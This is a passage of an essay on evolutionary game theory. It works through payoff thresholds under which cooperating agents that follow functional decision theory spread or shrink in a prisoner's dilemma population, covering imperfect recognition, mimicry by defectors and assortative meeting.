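If FDT agents can't recognise one another at all, each has to choose one action for every opponent. When they make up a share f of the population, cooperating gives each of them 3f on average and defecting gives 1, so they cooperate if f is above 1/3. The defectors then get 1 + 4f, which is always more than 3f. The FDT agents' share shrinks even though they make the best choice available to them, because their cooperation helps the defectors more than it helps them. Once their share falls to 1/3, they start defecting and do exactly as well as everyone else. If they can randomise independently, they cooperate some of the time at lower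 shares too, and their share falls to 1/4.

Real recognition would lie somewhere in between. Suppose an FDT agent correctly identifies another one 90% of the time, but also mistakes 10% of defectors for FDT agents. If it cooperates whenever it identifies the other agent as FDT, FDT spreads only once it makes up more than about 6.3% of the population. Below about 5%, FDT agents would lose more by cooperating with misidentified defectors than they would gain by cooperating with each other, so they would do better to defect against everyone. Between 5% and 6.3%, cooperation would raise their payoffs, but defectors would still earn more.

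If defectors could successfully mimic FDT agents 90% of the time, cooperation would decline no matter how common it was. Agents therefore need to recognise something hard to fake, such as the decision function itself, and not just a label that usually accompanies it.

FDT could also spread if similar agents tended to meet, even if they couldn't recognize each other. Suppose a fraction a of each agent's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random. Rare FDT agents who always cooperate then do better than defectors if a is above 1/3, and they can take over the population if a is above 1/2. These are the same thresholds as for partial dependence in this game, because in both cases a cooperator benefits only if cooperating makes it likely enough that the other player cooperates too. But selection depends only on how often cooperators meet. It would favor cooperation between Alice and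 Beth just as much as cooperation between two agents that run the same function, so a population could evolve to cooperate without any of its members following FDT.
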